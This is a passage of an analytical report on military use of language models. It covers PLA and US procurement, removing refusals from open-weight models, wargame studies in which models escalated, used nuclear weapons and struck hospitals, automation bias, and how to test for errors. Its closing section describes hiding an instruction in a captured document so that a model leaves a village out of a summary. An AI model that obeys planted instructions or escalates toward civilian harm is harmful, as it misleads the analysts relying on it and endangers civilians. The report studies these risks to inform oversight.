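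The notices cover very different kinds of work. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA unit that in August 2025 wanted one DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Project Maven's first classifier did at most one of these jobs. Another notice was for DeepSeek in a command system for a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for its use in tools for propaganda and "psychological attack".

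McFaul and Bresnick caution that public notices do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. Their full study of language-model procurement had not been published when they wrote in April 2026. An earlier study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 requests for AI of all kinds. Most of the requests reviewed had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapons system. But the requests date from 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, so the study can't show how much the PLA has adopted since.

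The newest records come from a joint investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes the notices they found:

- In October 2024 the military wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, where staff could adapt them.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with DeepSeek and Qwen.
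- In May it asked for comments on a project to develop software and agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax. All four had to run on an internal network with no internet access.
- In July it wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.

The committees also cite a 10 July notice for a cyber range, a network on which staff practice attacks and defense. DeepSeek was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on it. McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a notice they date to March 2025, so the two accounts may concern the same project. The committees' chairmen have a reason to stress the danger because they want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, but their committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

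In the clearest report of actual use, the South China Morning Post said that PLA hospitals used DeepSeek to provide treatment plans, according to FDD (2025), a policy brief from an American think tank. The PLA also reportedly used it in personnel management. Haver cites a Chinese contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence, but warns that sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

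In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. According to Taipei Times, DeepSeek powers it. The launch does not establish whether any military unit uses the P60 or what DeepSeek does in it. At that speed the vehicle covers 14 meters a second, so fast specialized software probably steers it, while DeepSeek might interpret orders or suggest a route.

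Chinese military researchers have also drawn on closed American models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found researchers training small local models on the output of OpenAI and Anthropic models, a technique called distillation. A Ukrainian summary of the review, Головне в Україні's *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ*, describes a PLA unit that could not use outside models for classified material. The unit had GPT-3.5 write short descriptions of computer code, then used them to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks.

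A distilled model acquires only some of the original model's abilities, and Anthropic warned that it may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but a developer cannot take back answers that someone has already collected for distillation.

### Llama in the American armed forces

On 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to the American government, including the military, and to defense contractors. According to Fortune (2024), Oracle was adapting Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents to help technicians diagnose problems faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyze data. Anyone could already download the model, so Meta was mainly giving permission, which matters more to an American contractor that Meta could sue than to a foreign army.

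On the same day, Scale AI, which later led the Thunderforge planning project, announced Defense Llama, its version of Meta's Llama 3 fine-tuned for tasks such as planning military operations and understanding an adversary's weaknesses. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) states that the model is available only in controlled government environments, through the company's Donovan platform. The model's training data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, according to SourceForge's *Defense Llama*, a software listing that repeats Scale AI's own description. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that officials were already using the model on classified networks in experiments and operations.

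Scale AI's advertisement showed Defense Llama answering a question about which bombs to use against a concrete building. Weapons experts who examined the answer for The Intercept (2024) found it poor. Trevor Ball said it misidentified the warhead of two guided bombs and included a 500-pound penetrating bomb that is not in the American arsenal. He also called such advice "worthless" without more information about the building. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, the director of Armament Research Services, considered the answer so generic that it would help almost no one.

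Scale AI replied that the image was meant to show only that a customized model can respond to military questions, not what Defense Llama can do. One advertisement is weak evidence of the product's error rate, but specialized training does not reliably prevent errors of this kind. A model trained on doctrine can still name a bomb that doesn't exist, while a search of a munitions database would have returned only bombs listed in it.

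In May 2026 the Pentagon added open-weight suppliers to its classified networks when it signed agreements with seven companies. The companies included the chipmaker Nvidia and the open-model startup Reflection, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). TechSpot reports that Nvidia's agreement centers on its Nemotron models, which can drive agents. The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (Washington Technology, 2026).

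Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had complained about relying on Claude, called open source "a new effort here at the department". Officials had been using Defense Llama on classified networks since 2024, though the effort may have been new as department-wide policy. Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon gave no date for making the models available. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* announces that Palantir will use Nemotron models in government systems not connected to unsecured networks. The announcement does not show that any officer has used Nemotron in Maven Smart System.

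### Who controls the model

How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on whether its parameters are public and where it runs. Claude Gov is an intermediate case because its parameters are not public but it runs on a classified network.

| | Closed model on the developer's servers | Closed model on a classified network | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting uses | The developer can set terms, block requests and close accounts | The developer can set terms but can't enforce them technically | The developer can only set license terms |
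| Removing refusals | The developer | The developer, by supplying a new version | Anyone with the file |
| Fine-tuning for one task | The customer, if the developer offers it | The customer, if the developer agrees | The customer |
| Freezing a version for tests | The developer decides how long a version stays available | The customer decides when to install a replacement | The customer can keep a version indefinitely |
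| Auditing | The developer can see requests, and the customer can test answers | The customer can test answers and keep logs | The customer can also examine and alter the parameters |

An army can use its control over an open-weight model to restrict it to a narrow task. For example, staff could fine-tune a model only to judge from patrol reports whether a bridge is damaged, limit its answers to "yes", "no" or "unclear", and measure its error rate.

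Testers could then calculate a checksum of the parameter file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one parameter. If the copy at a headquarters has the same checksum, it has the same parameters as the copy the testers examined. Customers who use a model on a developer's servers have to take the developer's word that it is the model the testers examined.

Specialized training does not by itself make a system narrow. Haver judges that the PLA and Chinese defense companies are probably prioritizing models fine-tuned for intelligence work because they recognize the limits of general-purpose models. But ChatBIT and Defense Llama, like any chatbot, still fail the first two tests of narrowness.

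An army can use the same access to remove a model's restrictions. Developers train a model to refuse requests by adjusting its parameters, and further training can undo those adjustments. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

Armies have some good reasons to remove a model's refusals. A bomb-disposal team can't use a model that declines to discuss explosives, and the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse a request at a critical moment. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon's own engineers could look for unwanted refusals and train them away. But it is hard to confine the change to those refusals, and training a model to answer every question about explosives might also make it willing to write threats to a prisoner's family.

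Fine-tuning for a harmless task can also weaken refusals by accident. This hardly matters while the bridge model can give only three answers, but it would matter a great deal if another office removed that limit and used the model as a chatbot. The tests on bridge reports would not have covered its responses to other requests.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models improve security because outsiders can inspect them, according to TechSpot. Testers can run unlimited experiments on a downloaded model and study its internal calculations, but they still can't predict everything it will do. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The same could be true of an American model that somebody has altered.

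A frozen version also keeps its faults. If Meta discovered a serious flaw in Llama, it could publish a corrected version but not install it on users' computers. Some users might not know they had the faulty version, because a supplier can download a model, adapt it and sell it under another name. The chairmen of the two House committees have called for a standard that would let buyers identify the original model in such products.

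## Experiments on language models in military decisions

Outsiders cannot test the models that run on classified networks, so researchers have put publicly available models into fictional crises and recorded their choices. Other researchers have tested how readily people follow a computer's advice.

### The early war games

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024). Elbaum and Panter (2025), who later rebuilt part of it, describe the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. One language model played eight countries, each with its own history and aims, through a 14-day crisis. Each day it picked actions for every country from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. A language model then summarized the day, and every country received the summary before its next turn.

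Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. Each model played three scenarios (one neutral, one starting with an invasion and one with a cyberattack) ten times, for a total of 150 games. Every action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Jumps in escalation were unpredictable, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

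GPT-4-Base escalated most, but it was the only one of the five models without further training on human ratings of its answers, so its results are weak evidence about finished products. The scoring also gives rare events a lot of weight, since it takes 30 acts of disarmament to offset one nuclear attack. All five models are now several generations old.

Rivera's games had no human players, so they could not show whether people would have done better. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the study found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study more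 cautiously, saying the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts'.

### How much depends on the instructions

Elbaum and Panter tested whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation. They reran the neutral opening with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training, and played ten games with each setting.

The researchers first changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word fragment. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent.

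They then left the temperature at 1 and added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. The score fell by 8 percent when they added a short summary of research on escalation, by 28 percent when they told the model to write down how it would balance its aims against the risk of provoking others, and by 57 percent when they told it to write down ways to de-escalate.

If so few words can more than halve the score, Rivera's results reflect both the models and their instructions, and other instructions might have produced much calmer games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model is thin evidence for that conclusion. With the original settings, the model took 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six across all ten games. The de-escalation instruction reduced this to zero, but one or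 two unusual games could account for the drop.

The researchers also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave up everything it wanted would have received an excellent score. Even with the best instruction, the crisis grew worse over the 14 days, though more slowly.

If 50 words of instructions can make a model less aggressive, a similarly short text can probably make it more so. This is of some concern for a headquarters using MSS, where the person who builds an assistant writes its instructions.

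### Nuclear crises in 2026

Payne, of King's College London, had newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose what it would actually do. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

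At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. The following table gives the share of games in which each model went further:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is based on three cases of all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program's accident rule escalated the model's less extreme choice.

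GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game to the other models. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. Payne notes that the deadline was part of the scenario, so the rest of the story may have contributed to the change.

No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may leave models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design is another possible cause. Every match had a winner, and one of the two powers had a leader described as tolerant of risk, so some of the aggression was built into the scenario.

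Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but people playing the same game would be a fairer comparison than real leaders, who know that real people will die. Drinkall, whose experiment is described below, cites Emery's (2021) hypothesis that very abstract computer-assisted war games encourage escalation among human players too, because they hide the harm to people.

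Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, ran a much larger test that did not involve a game. They wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios and varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording. This produced 9,514 questions, which eight models each answered five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend either no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

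The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 percent (Zhipu's GLM). Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2, which took part in both experiments, used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games but recommended their use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 percent chance of nuclear use in each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28 percent of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since a single question has no opponent who keeps escalating and no deadline for defeat.

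The country mattered more than the wording. Across all eight models, the share of nuclear recommendations averaged 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. According to Elbaum and Panter, an earlier test led by Jensen found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, but its scenarios were about foreign policy in general. Jensen and colleagues warn that differences between countries are not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. An American staff might want such differences when a model plays the enemy in a war game, as long as the model doesn't exaggerate them.

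Nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM when the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The other five models showed no significant change. The test's main weakness is its fixed list of answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models picked it in 19 percent of the escalation answers, often to combine two options or attach conditions to one.

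### Strikes on civilian targets

A model can keep a conflict limited and still choose unlawful targets. The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish military from civilian targets and attack only the military ones. Some targets are dual-use, such as a bridge that carries army trucks and commuters. Attacking one can be lawful if it gives a military advantage and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

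Drinkall adapted Rivera's game to measure how models treat these targets. One model played six unnamed countries in a 14-turn air conflict, and each country took three actions per turn from a list of 30. Five of the actions were strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games, with 10 set in the South China Sea, 10 in Eastern Europe and 10 in the Middle East.

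Drinkall counted the civilian and dual-use strikes and gave each type of strike an expected number of civilian casualties based on three real attacks. A bridge counts as 5 casualties, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. A model that strikes four bridges and a hospital would average 46 casualties per strike.

| Model | Civilian strikes per game | Games with at least one | Dual-use strikes per game | Expected casualties per strike, last five turns |
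|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.5 | about two-thirds | 17.4 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | about one-third | 16.8 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.9 | about one-sixth | 14.8 | 23 |

The casualty figures cover only civilian and dual-use strikes. They rose during the game for all three models, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The region made little difference to the number of civilian strikes. The differences between models are less certain than they appear in the table. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini, and the models did not differ significantly on dual-use strikes.

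The six countries took 252 actions per game. Choosing at random from the list would have produced about 42 civilian strikes, and even Llama chose far fewer. This suggests that the models distinguished between the targets, though not reliably, and even a single deliberate attack on a hospital is a serious violation. Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged aggression. The three models also predate the ones that Jensen and colleagues tested.

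The targets in Drinkall's simulation were accurately labeled, so when the simulated commander bombed a hospital, it had selected an option labeled "hospital". A staff tool in MSS would more likely help rank or describe sites that analysts had already classified as military, and it might never be given a target labeled as a hospital. Drinkall's results are therefore evidence about whether a model will avoid a known civilian target when nobody reviews its decision.

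The results of Drinkall's game don't indicate whether a model would recognize a civilian target that isn't identified as one. Target records listed the school in Minab as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A model that never selected a civilian target in the game could still have written a convincing case for striking the school.

### Asking the same question again

Two officers who ask a model about the same crisis may get different advice. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured this inconsistency in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They described a crisis in the Taiwan Strait to five models from 2023 and 2024 and asked them to advise the American president in their own words. Each model answered the same question 20 times, and the researchers repeated this exercise 20 times per model.

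The researchers compared every pair of answers with a program that scores how much two texts differ in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate the score, they first altered ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging the sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a real difference in meaning.

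All five models gave advice that differed in meaning from one attempt to the next. GPT-4 varied most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least. Lowering the temperature removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. However, even with the temperature at zero, rewording the question without changing its meaning could change the advice of most models more than randomness had. A low temperature therefore makes the advice more consistent when an officer repeats a question word for word, but not when a colleague asks it in other words.

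The score measures how much responses differ, not how good they are. Two sound plans for the same crisis can have little in common, and a staff developing courses of action wants its options to differ. The variation is a problem mainly when an officer asks only once and assumes the model would give the same answer again.

Newer models still answer the same question differently from run to run. In the escalation scenarios, Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of questions. Even a model that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time, however, would give it in all five runs for only about 44 percent of questions. It is more worrying that for 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 percent of questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 13 percent.

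Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in these scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Whether people follow bad advice

A model's bad advice does less harm if people reject it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it when it is right. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units involved habitually left the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

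Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds the person then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

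People changed their answers in 23 percent of these rounds. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. The researchers estimated that people with the least background would switch 20 percent of the time, people with a little more 25 percent, and people with the most 16 percent. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a technology. But switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible.

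The people who will use these systems may behave differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the civilians. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, but the description hardly affected the civilians. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials. The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that their military education may have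 helped.

The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing, which gave them good reason to accept advice. Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did well in practice switched less, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect skill at recognizing aircraft rather than better judgment about AI. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI widely familiar, while the cadets took it in 2025.

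Neither experiment used a language model or serving staff officers. The adviser gave a one-word answer that people could often check against a picture. A language model also gives reasons, and a commander who reads that an enemy is preparing to attack has no picture of the enemy's intentions to check that against. An aid that performs well can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

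### From the games to a headquarters

In the games by Rivera, Payne and Drinkall, the model was in command. Its actions took effect, the other countries responded, and the model faced a crisis it had helped to create. In MSS, a person decides whether to act on the model's advice, so one aggressive recommendation need not lead to another. The rising casualties in Drinkall's games might not occur if officers made the decision at every turn, but they might still occur if an assistant worked from its own earlier drafts or if officers had too little time to question its drafts.

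Jensen et al. and Shrivastava et al. instead asked models for advice, which is closer to the way a staff uses them. But they asked for one recommendation from a short description, without giving the model the documents, software and standing instructions that an assistant in MSS would have. Jensen et al. say that any system configured this way needs its own evaluation.

Military versions such as Claude Gov and Defense Llama also differ from the public models in their safeguards or training. Drinkall thinks the risks in the public models could plausibly survive retraining for military use, because harmful tendencies are hard to remove. Retraining could also reduce or worsen those risks, and only tests on the military versions would show which. The loss of refusals might matter less than expected in such tests, because the public models hardly ever refused. Even GLM, which had the highest rate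 of failing to answer, gave a valid answer more than 99 percent of the time in Jensen and colleagues' tests. The choice of model also matters, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested xAI's Grok, which the Pentagon says is now available in MSS.

The experiments may differ most from real intelligence work in their data. They present invented crises in a page or two of clear text in which every statement is true. Intelligence officers work with contradictory reports, informants of unknown reliability and records that nobody has updated for years. A more relevant experiment would give experienced officers realistic files with planted errors, such as a school listed as a barracks. Some officers would work with a language model and some without, and the researchers would count the errors each group caught before approving a strike.

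## Do general-purpose models remove the safety of narrow components?

There is no experiment on realistic target files, so the answer has to rely on reasoning about how these systems work and on what is known about the cases.

### The cases compared

In this table, the steps to a weapon are the human decisions that normally come between the software's output and the use of force.

| Case | Task | Input | Output | Steps to a weapon | Who can change the model | Public test evidence |
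|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's image classifiers | Mark objects | Images | Boxes, labels, scores | Analyst's check, target approval, strike order | The government and its suppliers | Accuracy figures from several settings |
| Language models in MSS | Search, summarize, draft | Any text, plus data a builder supplies | Any text, plus permitted edits | Target approval, strike order | The developer trains a new version and the Pentagon installs it | No error rates |
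| Anduril and OpenAI | Condense alerts about drones | Data on aerial threats | Probably short text | Possibly one operator's decision | Not public | None, and no known fielded product |
| Drone swarm contest | Turn orders into commands | Speech, text or touch | Digital commands | Operator's order, plus any confirmation the software requires | Anyone with the file, for OpenAI's open model | Results due when the contest ends |
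| Thunderforge | Draft and wargame plans | Operational data, a planner's aims | Draft plans | Commander's approval, orders to units | Not public | None |
| Air Force sprints (may not use language models) | Propose actions, weapons and plans | Briefing documents, simulated battle data | Ranked options, plans | Officer's choice, further planning | The software companies | 97 percent of the best program's plans valid in one simulation |
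| Marine and Transcom summaries | Condense reports | Reports, cables, foreign media | Short text | Several staff decisions | Not public | None |
| Unit 8200's Arabic model | Answer questions about monitored people | Questions, intercepted Arabic | Any text | Officer's decision to arrest or strike | The unit | None, and no confirmed use |
| ChatBIT and DeepSeek in China | Intelligence and many other tasks | Varies | Mostly text | Mostly unknown | The army and its contractors | Mainly developers' own claims |
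| Defense Llama | Planning, studying adversaries | Any text | Any text | Staff review, target approval | Scale AI | One advertised answer, which experts faulted |

Accuracy figures are public only for the image classifiers and the Air Force sprints. In both, testers could mark an answer as right or wrong, which fits the idea that narrow tasks are easier to test. But classifiers have also been in use longer, and the Pentagon may have secret results for its language models.

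The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reports to Congress every year on how new weapons and software perform. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for Maven Smart System (MSS) among its joint or Army programs. The report covers the year to September 2025, before the Pentagon ordered MSS to become a program of record, so the missing entry doesn't mean anyone avoided testing it.

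### The argument

The argument that language models make these systems less safe has four steps:

1. Specialized programs are safer because each has a limited set of outputs and one task that people can test.
2. A general-purpose language model has neither property.
3. Once somebody connects the model to the specialized programs, the whole system becomes open-ended.
4. The whole system therefore becomes less safe.

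All four steps face serious objections, and the last is the hardest to establish.

### Narrow programs also fail

Some of the evidence against narrow software comes from critics of general-purpose models. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) warn in *Mind the Gap* against building military systems on commercial general-purpose models. But the precedents they cite for error-prone predictions and high civilian casualties are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli targeting programs that are not general-purpose models.

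+972 Magazine reported that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would be 3,000 people on a list of 30,000 names. Lavender comes close to passing all three tests of narrowness because it had one task, a limited output and a reported error rate. But a known error rate protects people only if someone refuses to use a program when its rate is too high, and the army used Lavender despite its rate.

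Narrow programs can also perform a broader task when combined. Suppose a classifier mislabels a truck as a missile launcher, a tracker follows it and a ranking program proposes the nearest jet. None of these programs can plan a strike alone, but together they have proposed one, and the classifier's error can pass through the later steps uncorrected. MSS could do much of this before it had a language model.

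Even so, testers can list everything such a chain might propose, which they can't do for the plans a language model might write. With 200 detected objects and 30 available aircraft, there are 6,000 possible pairings, and a program could check each one against the no-strike list in seconds. Specialized programs may fail often, but people can count their failures and learn to recognize them.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

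Khlaaf and colleagues favor testing these systems the way engineers test other safety-critical systems, against a claim specific enough for a test to refute. For the function that reads patrol reports and can only answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" when asked whether a bridge is damaged, a suitable claim is that it makes an error on fewer than one report in a thousand.

Suppose the function has a probability p of making an error on each report. The chance that it gets n independent reports right is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen no errors can look for the highest p that would still give such a clean result 5 percent of the time:

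```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

After 3,000 trials without an error, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. After 60, it is 5 percent. An officer who has tried an assistant 20 times without seeing a mistake can rule out only error rates above about 14 percent, so users' first impressions of a new model are weak evidence of its accuracy.

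Even a maximum error rate of 0.1 percent isn't especially strict for targeting. At that rate, 13 of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran would have been wrong.

The calculation works for the bridge function because the test reports resemble the ones it will receive, each report is a separate trial, and people can agree on what counts as an error. Open-ended questions can violate all three conditions.

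An officer can ask a chatbot about anything, so testers don't know which questions to sample. If they spread 3,000 questions evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, each kind gets three trials. Even if the chatbot makes no errors in those three, testers can rule out only error rates above 63 percent for that kind of task.

The overall result can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the model always fails on one kind of question, which makes up one in 10,000 of the questions officers ask in peacetime. A random sample of 3,000 questions has a 74 percent chance of including none of these. If a war raises their share to one in ten, the same model's error rate will be at least 10 percent.

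Trials are often less independent than they look. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers on nuclear policy, but from only 151 scenarios. Researchers learn a lot about a scenario by repeating it, but much less about how a different crisis would go.

People may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Drinkall points out that strategic decisions in a conflict rarely have a single right answer, and that the usual AI benchmarks, which test factual recall, reasoning and code, are poorly suited to them. Testers can't say whether a trial was free of failures if officers can't agree on whether a plan is sound.

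Image classifiers avoid these problems only in part. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, warns that small changes in input often cause chaotic changes in machine-learning systems. That applies to classifiers as well as language models, and Maven's classifiers struggled in snow. But testers can list many of the conditions that matter for an image, such as weather, altitude and viewing angle, and collect examples of each, while they have no comparable list of everything an officer might ask a language model.

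### Holding a general model to one task

The bridge function could run on Claude or ChatGPT and still have limited outputs and a testable task, even though the model inside it could write a poem. This is the obvious objection to the claim that general-purpose models lack both properties.

Eric Drexler made a broader case for this kind of design in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that a collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, could give people very broad abilities. One of these services could be developing new ones. No single system would need to pursue open-ended goals of its own.

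Drexler was writing about AI far more capable than any that existed in 2019, and not about targeting. But the services he describes are limited to their tasks, whatever else the models inside them could do. His argument therefore supports running the bridge function on a general-purpose model, and it gives officers a reason to prefer task-limited functions to an all-purpose chat window.

However, the limit is set in the function rather than the model, so a colleague with the right permissions could remove it in minutes, and the earlier tests would no longer apply. MSS also offers Maven Threads, which accepts any document and any question. An officer with an urgent question that no function covers will probably use that instead. The claim that general-purpose models remove the safety of narrow components therefore holds for a chatbot but not for a well-built function, even when the same model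 runs both.

### From advice to action

A language model in MSS only advises, and officers decide what to do. If that description is complete, the model's open-endedness affects what officers read but not what the rest of the system does.

Narrow components remain roughly as safe when an assistant can only read their data. The assistant may summarize the data wrongly, but it can't change a record or give another program a bad instruction. An agent with tools can do both. Suppose an old search form allowed 200 different requests, and testers approved each one. An agent that makes six requests in a row could do so in 200^6, or 64 trillion, different sequences, which is too many to test one by one.

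In the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) announced Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In Anthropic's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed as an undisputed fact that a language model's mistaken judgments pose greater risks when the model acts with little or no human supervision.

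Advice can also narrow a commander's choices. Drinkall distinguishes software that shows commanders what is happening from software that proposes what to do, and says the second kind "reshapes the decision space". If a model drafts three plans for striking a launcher, the commander will probably pick one of them, even though an option the model left out, such as waiting for another drone pass, might have been better.

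A harder objection is that targeting was already open-ended before language models, because staff officers are general-purpose too. They accept any question and can write any plan, and a major is not tested on 3,000 launchers before she can nominate one as a target. Armed forces manage this with training, supervision and second opinions.

Those methods work partly because different officers make different mistakes. A model can make the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it, and MSS has more than 100,000 users. Asking the same model for a second opinion gives much less protection than asking another officer. Connecting a language model makes the software more open-ended, but how much this matters depends on what the model can change and whether anyone checks its work independently.

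### Hostile instructions and poisoned data

A language model receives both its instructions and its source documents as text, and it may mistake part of a document for an instruction. An enemy who expects an intelligence staff to run a captured document through a model could hide an instruction in it to leave a certain village out of the summary. If the model follows that instruction, an analyst who reads only the summary won't know that anything is missing.

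Planting false documents is an old trick. In 1943 British intelligence released a corpse carrying false letters off the coast of Spain to mislead the Germans about the invasion of Sicily. A reader who believes a false letter can draw many wrong conclusions from it. When a language model reads a planted document, an instruction hidden in the text might also change how the model treats genuine reports or, if it has an editing tool, what it writes in a target's record.

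Intelligence staffs are unusually exposed to this because their adversaries write much of what they read. Keeping a model off the public internet doesn't solve the problem if officers bring hostile documents onto the network. An enemy can also fool an image classifier, for example with a decoy tank, but the classifier can only mislabel or miss an object.

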